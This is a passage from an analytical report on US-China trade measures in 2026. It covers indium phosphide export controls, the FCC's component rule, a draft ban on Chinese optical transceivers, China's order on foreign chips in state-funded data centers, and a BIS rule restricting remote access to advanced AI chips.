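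Washington could in theory stop American companies from selling processors and lasers to Innolight, but that would disrupt the supply of modules to US data centers, including models the draft ban would not cover. Caixin's *U.S. Drafts Ban on Chinese Optical Modules, Exposing Mutual Supply Chain Risks* (2026) describes the dependence as mutual in its title, and the division of labor supports this.

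### Indium phosphide, a lever already half pulled

China had a similar choice. The material analysts mentioned most often was indium phosphide. Manufacturers grow it into crystals, cut the crystals into thin wafers (substrates) and build lasers on them. Zhou (2026) estimates in *The Material Crunch* that more than half of the optical chips in high-speed modules are made on these wafers.

In February 2025, 18 months before the transceiver draft, MOFCOM and the customs administration had already begun requiring export licenses for indium phosphide. *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen, Mo, Martina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price of a six-inch wafer had since risen 250% to $5,000. AXT, the world's second-largest producer, makes most of its wafers in China. It received its first export permits only in June 2025 and still had a large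 backlog a year later.

Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, traveled to China with Trump in May 2026, partly to raise the delays in indium phosphide exports, and US and Chinese negotiators discussed the delays in Seoul before the summit. China began approving another batch of exports late that month, but *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) found that the relief was limited. The Next Web's *China tightens indium phosphide checks as AI demand climbs* reported closer scrutiny of exports. Both accounts could be true if officials approved some shipments while checking others more closely.

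In August, China could have refused licenses or processed them even more slowly. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge told Chen and colleagues that Beijing could "slow or condition" exports of upstream materials instead of blocking finished optical products. It could do this without an announcement, and foreign buyers would struggle to prove a connection with the FCC.

If China withheld wafers, Coherent would be hit especially hard because it gets most of its wafers from AXT, whereas Lumentum relies mainly on the Japanese producers Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals. Coherent is also the largest Western module maker in Counterpoint's ranking, so it would be among the first suppliers American buyers turned to if the FCC shut out Innolight. China could therefore restrict the supply of replacement modules just as a ban increased demand for them. TrendForce likewise expects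 tighter wafer exports to widen the shortage.

China's control is incomplete, though. China mined or refined about 70% of the world's indium in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, but The Next Web (2026) applies that percentage to indium phosphide. Sumitomo and AXT together make almost 80% of indium phosphide wafers, and JX makes about 10%. Sumitomo told Chen and colleagues that Chinese controls had not affected its production, but it uses much of its output internally and cannot easily supply every buyer whose orders AXT fails to fill.

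### Rare earths and finished modules

Cignal AI lists isolators, which stop reflected light from disturbing a laser, among the optical components at risk from China's rare-earth controls. It also notes that much of the packaging and many passive components come from China. A return to the October 2025 controls would affect cars, aircraft and weapons as well as data centers. Beijing would also be breaking the Busan truce, which covered its whole trade with the United States, to protect one industry from a ban that might never be issued.

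The bluntest option was to stop exporting modules to the United States. This would affect American buyers far sooner than a ban on new models, because it could include products the FCC had left alone. But Chinese companies would immediately lose the revenue that Beijing wanted to protect. A Chinese export ban would also be hard to apply to modules made in Thailand, unless it covered technology or parts sent there from China.

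China earns far less from wafers than from modules, so withholding wafers would cost it less in direct sales. The larger loss would come from disruption to its own module makers. Chinese modules use lasers from Coherent, so a wafer shortage at Coherent could slow Innolight's production too. Zhou calls China "both chokeholder and a sufferer" in this industry, and Cignal AI describes an exchange of such restrictions as "mutually assured destruction".

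Every delay also gives foreign customers another reason to leave. Coherent said in May that it was doubling its wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and planned to more than double it again by the end of 2027. LandMark, a Taiwanese optical company, signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April. New plants usually take two to three years, so China's leverage would probably last into 2028 and then weaken.

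Chinese wafer makers were meanwhile expanding and looking for foreign customers. Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal* reports that a Chinese company announced on 9 November that its subsidiary would supply wafers to Coherent's European factories for three years. The contract is worth about $200 million a year, which the company can collect only if Beijing keeps granting export licenses.

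## September 2026: transceivers stay out of a new FCC rule and the truce is extended

On 11 September 2026 the FCC published a rule that denies authorization to devices containing certain parts from companies on the Covered List. No major Chinese transceiver maker was on the list, and several news outlets reported that transceivers had escaped restriction. The draft transceiver ban that Reuters had described in August was a separate measure, and officials were still working on it in November.

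### What the component rule forbids

The FCC had refused since 2022 to authorize new telecommunications equipment made by Huawei, but it would still authorize another company's product containing a Huawei chip. In October 2025 it closed part of this gap by refusing devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter, a ready-made radio unit. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC order containing the component rule, extends the refusal to "logic-bearing hardware components".

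The term covers almost any part that does digital work. A chip, module or other physical part qualifies if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9 kilohertz (9,000 cycles per second), or if it generates radio-frequency energy to process data. The threshold is so low because 9 kilohertz is the lowest frequency at which the FCC regulates interference. Even a cheap microcontroller runs at millions of cycles per second. Screws, housings, cables, resistors and plain battery cells do not count. A battery's management system and a motor's controller probably do, but not the bare motor.

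The wireless industry trade group CTIA objected that some of these chips never handle user traffic. The FCC replied that a compromised chip could stay inactive for years or cause power spikes that disrupt communications without reading any data.

The rule applies only if a company identified on the Covered List, or one of its subsidiaries or affiliates, made the part. *The FCC Looks Inside the Box*, a summary by the law firm Dickinson Wright, gives Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua as examples. The rule does not affect companies listed only for their services, such as China Telecom's American arm, or companies that merely make products in one of the list's newer foreign-made categories, such as routers.

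In October 2025 the FCC had asked whether to go much further and refuse devices with digital parts from any company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, which would have included every transceiver maker in China. It declined to do so in July, citing a "lack of support in the current record", but reserved the right to return to the idea. It also left out software and firmware from listed companies, but kept that question open too.

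The FCC's public draft of early July, the *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, already limited the component ban to parts from listed companies, so transceivers did not drop out at the last minute. The edits the FCC says it made after releasing that draft followed complaints from online marketplaces about new duties to display FCC identification numbers beside the products they sell.

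The FCC adopted the order on 22 July and released it the next day. Publication in the Federal Register on 11 September only started a 30-day waiting period, and the rule took effect on 13 October, according to the Chinese financial site CFi (2026). Many reports in September called the rule new or newly finalized, although the FCC had settled its contents two weeks before Reuters reported the draft transceiver ban.

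### A camera with a Huawei chip

Suppose an American company designs a security camera, has it assembled in Mexico and applies for authorization in November 2026. The video processor inside comes from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary.

The processor is a digital part running far above the threshold, and its maker counts as Huawei. The FCC therefore has to decide whether it would authorize the camera if Huawei had made all of it. Huawei's entry on the Covered List includes all its video surveillance equipment, so the FCC refuses to authorize the American camera.

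The camera could go on sale if Huawei had supplied only the metal housing, or if the processor came from a Chinese company that is not on the list. An electronic piano with the HiSilicon processor would probably be allowed, since Huawei's entry covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, not musical instruments.

If the FCC had authorized the camera before 13 October, the company could keep importing and selling it. An application already pending on that day would also be exempt, unless the company later amended it to change one of the digital parts.

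If a camera had a Hikvision processor, the outcome would depend on the camera's intended use. Hikvision's equipment is on the list only for uses such as public safety and guarding critical infrastructure, and the FCC does not authorize any equipment in that category until it has approved the company's plan for keeping its products out of those uses. The component rule applies the same condition to other manufacturers' cameras that contain Hikvision parts.

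### Why Chinese transceivers were outside the rule

An 800G module from Innolight meets the definition of logic-bearing hardware because it contains a signal processor and a microcontroller. Two comments quoted in the FCC's order name optical transceivers as examples. One came from David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Feith is the former official who had warned about Chinese control of American data centers. The two called the risks of such components "particularly pronounced with data centers".

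But Innolight is not on the Covered List. In June the Pentagon had added it to a list of Chinese military companies, which the component rule does not use. The rule therefore allows a switch containing Innolight modules unless another part came from a company on the Covered List.

Press coverage made this look like a reversal. In August, *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026), published in DIGITIMES, described new compliance risks for transceiver makers. Five weeks later the same outlet published *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026). Both articles are about the order of 22 July (FCC 26-50), and both headlines have some basis, because the order covers transceivers as a technology but not the main Chinese companies that make them.

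Other accounts contained mistakes. An article on Wallstreetcn wrongly said that the FCC had put transceivers on the Covered List on 22 July. CFi reported fears that the rule could cover the processors and microcontrollers in Chinese modules because they run faster than 9,000 cycles per second, as nearly every digital chip does. But a Chinese module maker would have a problem only if it used a chip from a listed company such as HiSilicon, and the American companies that supply Innolight's and Eoptolink's signal processors are not on the list.

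### Relief over the wrong measure

Innolight and Eoptolink shares rose on 11 September. The Chinese financial site CNFOL (2026) called the "FCC transceiver ban" a false alarm in its headline. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026), a Korean report that cites the South China Morning Post, also described relief in the AI data-center industry. It recalled earlier reports of a ban on new Chinese transceivers, then said the transceivers had been left out of the final rule, as if the FCC had been considering the ban and the rule in one document.

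The two measures differ in almost every respect:

| | Component rule | Draft transceiver ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status on 6 December | In force since 13 October | Apparently unpublished |
| Procedure | FCC order, after public comment | Probably a new Covered List entry, after a security agency's finding |
| What it stops | New devices with digital parts from listed companies | New transceiver models, probably with exemptions for many non-Chinese suppliers |
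| Effect on Innolight | None, unless it is listed or uses a listed company's chips | Could shut its new models out of the US market |

The FCC could therefore leave transceivers out of the first measure and still ban them with the second. The FCC had rejected the proposal to refuse parts from all Chinese companies, which gave investors one modest reason for relief. But the decision had been public since July, and Innolight's shares had still fallen sharply in August.

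The component rule could make a later ban much broader, depending on how officials word it. If they list "foreign-produced" transceivers as a category, the rule would not apply, because the FCC limited it to entries that identify companies. If they list transceivers made by Innolight, the FCC would also have to refuse other companies' transceivers that contain Innolight chips. If they list all communications equipment made by Innolight, the FCC would have to refuse any new switch with a built-in Innolight module or optical engine. TrendForce's warning about switches with Chinese optical parts would then come true, even for co-packaged optics.

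### Pressure, supply or law?

Chinese pressure, American supply needs and the rule's legal scope could each explain why transceivers stayed out of the rule. The order directly supports only the last explanation. The component rule depends on the Covered List, which did not include Innolight or Eoptolink, and the FCC states in the order that it cannot add companies to the list on its own initiative. No one needed to request an exemption for transceivers, and the order does not contain one.

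The FCC partly chose this scope, though. It relied on its general powers under the Communications Act as well as on the laws behind the list. It also considered the broader proposal on foreign adversaries but rejected it, citing the "enormous practical challenges" described in filings from CTIA, the cable industry, the device maker Garmin and a drone trade group. American companies therefore probably helped keep the rule narrow. Judging by the FCC's account, they complained about vague definitions and the burden of tracing parts, but do not seem to have argued that data centers would run short of transceivers.

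Lobbying over the supply of transceivers cannot explain the FCC's July decision, because it came afterwards. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, wrote to the FCC about transceivers on 13 August, three weeks after the FCC adopted the order. Microsoft and other companies raised their concerns with the White House that month or later. ITI had commented earlier on the component proposal, calling the category of logic-bearing hardware "overbroad and unworkable", but the FCC adopted it anyway.

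Chinese pressure is the least supported explanation for the omission of transceivers. The embassy's warning and the August package both came after the FCC adopted the component rule on 22 July. MOFCOM had protested against other FCC proposals in May, and the White House could have privately asked the FCC to avoid a fight before Xi's visit, a request that an FCC order would be unlikely to mention. But on 28 July the FCC added foreign-made robots and inverters to the Covered List, additions it would probably have held back first if it were trying to placate Beijing.

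Pressure and supply needs are much better explanations for the delay of the draft transceiver ban, which is a different question.

### Xi's visit to Washington

Trump hosted Xi at a White House state dinner on September 24. The two sides extended the trade truce into January 2027, adding less than three months to its original one-year term. They also agreed to hold talks on AI.

The FCC's restrictions had never been part of the truce. If Trump and Xi discussed them, neither side made a visible concession. In mid-November the bans on new foreign-made drones, routers, inverters and robots were still in place, and China had kept its August package.

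AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the FCC as a "notable exception" to Trump's softer approach to China. Beijing had answered the FCC's bans with limited countermeasures, then extended the truce while the bans stayed in force. Officials who wanted a transceiver ban could reasonably conclude that it would not end the truce either, although transceivers were a larger Chinese export to American data centers than anything the existing bans affected.

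The extension was so short that if officials published the ban in 2026, as they had hoped, they would do so just before the two governments had to decide whether to extend the truce again. MOFCOM could then impose the "further countermeasures" it had promised in August, or let some of its suspensions lapse in January without breaking the agreement.

In September a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a narrower bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. It would apply only to government purchases, so private AI data centers could still buy from Innolight.

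### The lobbying and the 3.2-terabit option

When ITI's August letter became public, JRJ (2026), another Chinese financial site, concluded that a blanket listing of transceivers had become less likely. The letter was weak evidence for this, since agencies often adopt rules that trade groups oppose. ITI had also urged the FCC to aim the Covered List at companies with clear links to foreign adversaries rather than at whole product categories. That approach would protect American and Japanese suppliers better than it would protect Innolight, although ITI also asked the FCC to leave transceivers off the list altogether.

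Reuters reported on 10 November that a handful of companies including Microsoft had met officials from the National Security Council and the White House science office (*EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech*, 2026). The companies warned that a ban could slow data-center construction and damage the American lead over China in AI. A week later Reuters reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Cisco and the cloud company CoreWeave had also taken part. Two people familiar with the meeting said the executives had told officials that American firms might need up to a decade to comply.

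A decade looks too long for the ban as first reported. It matches the upper end of networking vendors' estimates for building a complete domestic supply chain, but the draft would still have allowed foreign suppliers outside China and older Chinese models. Some American production was also planned. Guancha reports that the US company Starman and a Taiwanese partner announced a joint venture in October to make 800G and 1.6T modules in the United States, though its $45 million value is tiny compared with Innolight's revenue.

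The companies also warned that Beijing might retaliate by banning exports of indium phosphide, according to one of Reuters' sources. So China's leverage over the material became part of the argument in Washington, even though the embassy had never threatened to use it. This is the best evidence that fear of China affected the debate over the ban, but it does not show how much weight the White House gave the warning.

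Officials were meanwhile considering a much milder version. Morgan Stanley told clients in October that the administration might bar only Chinese transceivers that carry 3.2 terabits per second. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed on 10 November that officials were considering this threshold. Production of 3.2-terabit transceivers is not expected to ramp up until 2028, and widespread installation is expected in 2029.

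Such a ban would not cover today's 800G and 1.6T modules, including revised versions, which would remove most of the uncertainty about what counts as a "new" model. American suppliers would have about two years to expand. Innolight could probably still sell the 2.4T module it is developing for Google. Beijing would find it hard to argue that a ban on products not yet in volume production had already caused the "material harm" the embassy had set as its condition for responding. MOFCOM's threat would still apply, since it depended only on new US restrictions.

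The threshold makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on Chinese factories gradually, without causing a shortage in 2027, than as a security measure. An 800G module also has firmware and can also fail on command, so a limit based on speed would let data centers keep installing the kind of equipment that officials say worries them. The House Select Committee on China, led by Republican John Moolenaar, wanted firmer action. It said Innolight "should not be wiring America's data centers" and urged the FCC to keep new Chinese-linked transceivers out.

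### The draft on 6 December

On 17 November Reuters reported that the ban was moving forward despite the lobbying, citing three more people familiar with the matter. Like the sources in August, they stressed that the administration could still shelve it. Reuters attributed the ban's progress partly to a controversy over an alleged Chinese spy close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which had renewed calls in Washington for a tougher line on Chinese technology. The FCC did not comment. A White House official would not discuss the measure's progress but said that the agency's recent bans had brought billions of dollars of investment into American manufacturing.

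Investors reacted far less than in August, with Coherent's shares rising 2.2% and Lumentum's 1.5%. Investors may have doubted that the ban would be issued, or expected the milder version, which would bring American suppliers little new business before 2028.

The embassy's language was softer too. On 10 November it said China would "continue to firmly safeguard" its companies' rights, and a week later that it would "continue to do what is necessary" to defend them. The embassy did not repeat the August warning about "all necessary measures" or mention material harm in the statements Reuters carried.

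The FCC does not appear to have published a ban or added transceivers to the Covered List by 6 December. Innolight and Eoptolink could still seek authorization for new models. The administration had less than four weeks left to meet its original target of publishing the ban in 2026.

The FCC also had another way to restrict Chinese transceivers. Alongside the component rule, it had proposed that manufacturers disclose the hardware and software in their devices, and it had asked for comments on white labeling, in which one company sells another's product under its own name. Replies were due by 21 September, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*. Disclosure would help the agency find Innolight modules sold under an American brand. If the FCC returned to the proposal it had turned down in July, it could refuse new switches and servers with built-in transceivers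 from any Chinese company, without putting transceivers on the Covered List.

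## November 2025 to November 2026: the parallel dispute over AI chips

China began removing American chips from data centers that its government helped pay for months before the FCC drafted its transceiver ban. Many Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad until November 2026, when the US government moved to restrict those rentals too.

### China's order to state-funded data centers

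On 5 November 2025, six days after Trump and Xi met in Busan, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. The story, which Free Malaysia Today ran as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), cited two people familiar with the matter. They said regulators had already ordered data centers less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide case by case about projects that were further along.

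Suppose a city had helped pay for a data center designed for 5,000 Nvidia chips, and it was one-fifth finished, with 500 chips installed. The operator would have to remove the 500, cancel the other 4,500, adapt the building for chips from Huawei or another Chinese maker, and rework software written for Nvidia's chips. If the data center were half finished, the operator might be able to keep the Nvidia chips, but only with the regulators' consent.

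Most Chinese data centers have received some state money, so the guidance could affect much of the industry. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data-center projects since 2021. But Beijing did not publish the guidance, and it was unclear how widely regulators would apply it.

The order cost Nvidia less than those figures suggest, because the company had already lost most of its Chinese business. US export controls had kept its best chips out of China since 2022, and by autumn 2025 Nvidia put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, down from about 95%. Its remaining hope was to sell the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls. China's internet regulator had summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The US had a similar concern about transceivers, and neither government had publicly documented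 tampering with either product.

China's order was much harsher than the draft transceiver ban in one respect, because Chinese regulators were making some operators remove installed hardware, whereas the draft would leave installed modules alone. But the order applied only to projects with state money, while a Covered List entry would apply to every buyer in the United States.

The order preceded news of the transceiver draft by nine months, so it cannot have been a reply. But it weakens China's complaint that Washington was the side politicizing data-center equipment. During the first months of the truce, the Commerce Department shelved its restriction on Chinese data-center equipment while Beijing was removing American chips from its own data centers.

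### Beijing lets some Nvidia chips in

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Beijing's reluctance remained a major obstacle to sales.

Beijing partly relented in the summer. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported in July that it was set to allow limited H200 purchases. Analysts told her that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in China's AI industry and was still aiming for self-sufficiency. Chinese companies needed the chips to train large models, which domestic chips did less well.

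The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licenses, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, 100,000 H200s would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling.

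ByteDance and Tencent are private companies, so these deliveries do not show that Beijing had relaxed its order to state-funded data centers. That order was probably still in place. The licenses created a narrow exception to a separate, broader block on imports. According to James, Chinese chipmakers had largely taken over the market by then.

Beijing let in the H200s in the same month that it announced the August package against American restrictions. It could have blocked the chips as part of its retaliation, but it evidently cared more about training capacity. Washington similarly wanted to stop relying on Chinese transceiver modules but could not yet do without them.

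### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese AI company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still legally rent time on them in a data center in Malaysia or Thailand, send its training data there over the internet and download the finished model.

American export law allowed this because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced chips, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not apply to the supply of computing power over a network. It reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An operator therefore needed permission to ship a chip to Shanghai but not to let a customer there use one remotely.

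Washington began tightening its rules in May 2026, when it moved against a related loophole involving Chinese companies' overseas units. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told its data-center customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Foreign cloud companies feared losing business.

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its own restriction, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", which means the government can enforce it while still collecting public comments. The text refers throughout to "super intelligence" chips because a Trump executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in such documents.

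*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with the rule, which BIS did not write. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This matters for the truce because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of its main negotiators. Andrew Polk's theory about officials avoiding the White House's attention does not fit this rule.

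The rule came a week after Jensen Huang, the chip industry's best-known critic of export controls, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. His departure strengthened calls for tighter controls, but it cannot fully explain the rule, which Wiley calls "long-awaited".

### What counts as too much computing power

The main part of the rule concerns companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if the supplier knows the center will give such companies a "significant volume" of computing power. Under US export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen.

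According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. BIS uses this unit to compare chips that work with numbers of different sizes:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

The factor of two is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Multiplying by the bit length makes ratings for different number formats comparable, since a chip can usually process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips involved.

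Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, performs about 495 trillion multiply-and-adds per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, so a Chinese customer would reach the limit of 12,000,000 with roughly 760 chips. (Nvidia often advertises twice that speed by assuming that the chip can skip many zeros, a shortcut BIS does not count.) The H200 has the same rating as the H100. The newer B200 is rated at about 36,000, so about 330 chips would reach the limit.

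This is small next to the clusters of leading AI companies, which contain tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but a patient developer could still train a capable model with it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same processing speed. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips. The limit would make it very hard to train a model close to the best of late 2026, but not one at the level DeepSeek had reached two years earlier.

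The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer therefore cannot avoid it simply by dividing a large job among linked sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and suggests that companies consider commenting on this point.

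The distinction affects training more than answering users' questions. Chips have to exchange results throughout training, so a developer would struggle to train a large model on separate clusters of 700. Answering questions is easier to spread out, because a finished model can run on one server or a small group of them. *SemiAnalysis*, the chip research firm, expects Chinese labs to move training to China and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That could work if the overseas sites are small and independent, but BIS might treat them as linked if the labs shift users between them when demand rises.

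### A Malaysian operator under the new rule

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 10,000 H100s and rents 4,000 of them to an AI developer based in Beijing. If all customers pay the same price, 60% of the company's revenue comes from outside China, so it passes the test Nvidia had reportedly set. But the 4,000 chips give the developer about 63 million TPP, more than five times the BIS limit.

Because the company was already serving this customer, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or cut the customer back to about 750 chips. If it does neither, under the rule it will "face future export restrictions" and could find it hard to buy American chips again. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve some large Chinese customers and refuse others.

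The company could keep serving the Beijing customer without a license if the customer used the chips only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), operators must report such use. Operators may find the exemption hard to police because the same chips can also train a chatbot.

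Even if the Malaysian company drops its Chinese customer, it will need a license for its next shipment of advanced chips. The rule's second part requires licenses for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert chips. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt as long as their suppliers file reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia could therefore expand without a license, but it would still need one to rent 4,000 chips to the developer in Beijing.

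As with the FCC's category bans, much depends on the exemptions, and these exemptions favor American companies. The Malaysian company may lose business to its American neighbor even if it never helped a Chinese customer.

### Chinese-designed chips made abroad

The third part of the rule concerns factories that make or package advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had required them to presume that many advanced chips were meant for AI data centers, and so might need a license, unless they had grounds to think otherwise. The November rule removes some of those grounds when the chip's designer is from a country for which AI chips need a license.

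This complicates China's effort to replace Nvidia. A Chinese designer that wants an advanced chip made in Taiwan or South Korea will now find it harder to convince the manufacturer that the chip is not for AI. Washington was limiting both Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad and their access to foreign factories that could make substitutes. Beijing's 2025 order had increased demand for those substitutes.

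The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 but that was never used in practice. The repeal simplified chip exports to many other countries on paper, though the rules for five of them became stricter.

BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the possible consequences included import restrictions and a downgrade of a country's export-control status. Southeast Asian governments had to take this seriously because several hosted both American-equipped data centers and the factories of Chinese transceiver makers such as Innolight.

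For those transceiver makers, the most important term in the rule may be "ultimate parent", because BIS used it to judge users of computing power by who owns them rather than where they are. If the FCC applied the same test to transceivers, Innolight's overseas factories would not protect it.

### Early effects and a legal dispute

AIAIAI.FYI reports that by 5 December SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or canceled since the rule came out. The figure probably includes both lasting losses and contracts on hold while lawyers read the rule, and some of that business could return if BIS grants licenses.

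SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At 1.3 kilowatts each, that would be more than a million H100s. If the estimate is roughly right, stopping overseas rental would still leave Chinese companies with a large stock of American chips at home, and would make smuggling more tempting.

Lawyers disputed BIS's account of what earlier rules allowed. Wiley says earlier controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier projects of this kind were legal. The outcome matters to operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, because a license for future service would not necessarily protect them from penalties for past service.

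### MOFCOM's warning of 17 November

In a written answer on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, MOFCOM's spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The spokesperson said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened chip supply chains. China wanted Washington to return to consultation, but would "take countermeasures" to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests if Washington persisted.

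English reports differ slightly on the condition for China's response. EconoTimes says China would respond if the United States "acts unilaterally", while *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) has "if the US persists". The Chinese phrase, 一意孤行, means stubbornly going one's own way. "Persists" is the better translation here because Washington had already acted unilaterally by issuing the rule.

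MOFCOM had been milder about chips in June. When asked on 4 June about the earlier American move against chip loopholes, its spokesperson He Yongqian made the usual objections and asked Washington to correct its mistake, according to Xinhua, but did not threaten to respond. China retaliated twice over other American restrictions between that answer and the one in November.

The November warning also differs from the August statements in who spoke and what they were answering:

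| Date | Speaker | US measure | Status at the time | What would trigger a response | Response promised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 June | MOFCOM | Move against chip loopholes | Announced | Nothing stated | None |
| 4 August | Embassy | Transceiver ban | Unpublished draft | "Material harm" | "All necessary measures" |
| 5 August | MOFCOM | FCC and forced-labor measures | Mostly in force | New US restrictions | "Further countermeasures" |
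| 17 November | MOFCOM | Chip rental rule | Issued, in force two days later | The US persists | Countermeasures |
| 17 November | Foreign ministry | Chip rental rule | Issued, in force two days later | Nothing reported | "Do what is necessary" |
| 17 November | Embassy | Transceiver ban | Unpublished draft | Nothing reported | "Continue to do what is necessary" |

The last three rows come from a single day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the issued chip rule in almost the same words the embassy used for the transceiver draft. Only MOFCOM promised countermeasures, and only over the chip rule. That supports reading the embassy's August warning as a general diplomatic objection, since MOFCOM, which would have to carry out a threat, used firmer language only for a measure with a published text.

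MOFCOM's condition was also much easier to meet than the embassy's, because Washington would be persisting simply by leaving the rule in force.

Yet the new warning raises doubts about MOFCOM's promise of 5 August, because MOFCOM answered a major new restriction, the chip rule, with another conditional warning and an appeal for talks. It may have read the promise as covering only the kinds of measures it had complained about in August, or it may have wanted to avoid a confrontation in the week before Trump arrived in China.

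The claim that the rule broke the leaders' consensus is hard to assess, because MOFCOM did not say which commitment it meant. The published terms of the truce do not mention renting chips. But after Busan, BIS suspended for a year its rule extending trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Chinese officials could reasonably see a new restriction based on ownership as contrary to the spirit of that concession.

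### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The chip rule took effect the same day. If Xi asked Trump to withdraw or postpone it, he did not succeed, and the 17 February deadline still stood in early December.

The meeting does not seem to have extended the truce either. Two days before the meeting, Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the truce was due to end in January. Five days after the meeting, MOFCOM extended the gallium and germanium suspension, but only until 27 January 2027. The ministry would probably have chosen a later date if the leaders had just agreed to a longer truce.

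The truce has several reported end dates because its measures lapse on different days. Most of the one-year measures from Busan were due to lapse on 10 November 2026, but the September extension postponed their expiry to January. The suspension covering gallium and germanium was due to expire on 27 November, and MOFCOM extended it by exactly two months.

The chip rule, the draft transceiver ban and China's own chip restrictions remain unresolved, and upcoming deadlines make them likely subjects for the next negotiation. Comments on the BIS rule close on 19 January, the gallium suspension ends eight days later, and operators with large Chinese customers need their licenses three weeks after that. Washington could offer to approve some of those licenses without repealing the rule, much as Beijing let in some H200s without giving up its import controls.

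It was unclear on 6 December whether China had acted on its threat of 17 November. In June and August, China had retaliated within two weeks of new American measures, and by that standard a response to the chip rule was already due. But MOFCOM's decision on 24 November to let gallium and germanium exports continue suggested that China was holding back, since withholding those materials would have been one of the simplest ways to hurt American chip and optics makers.
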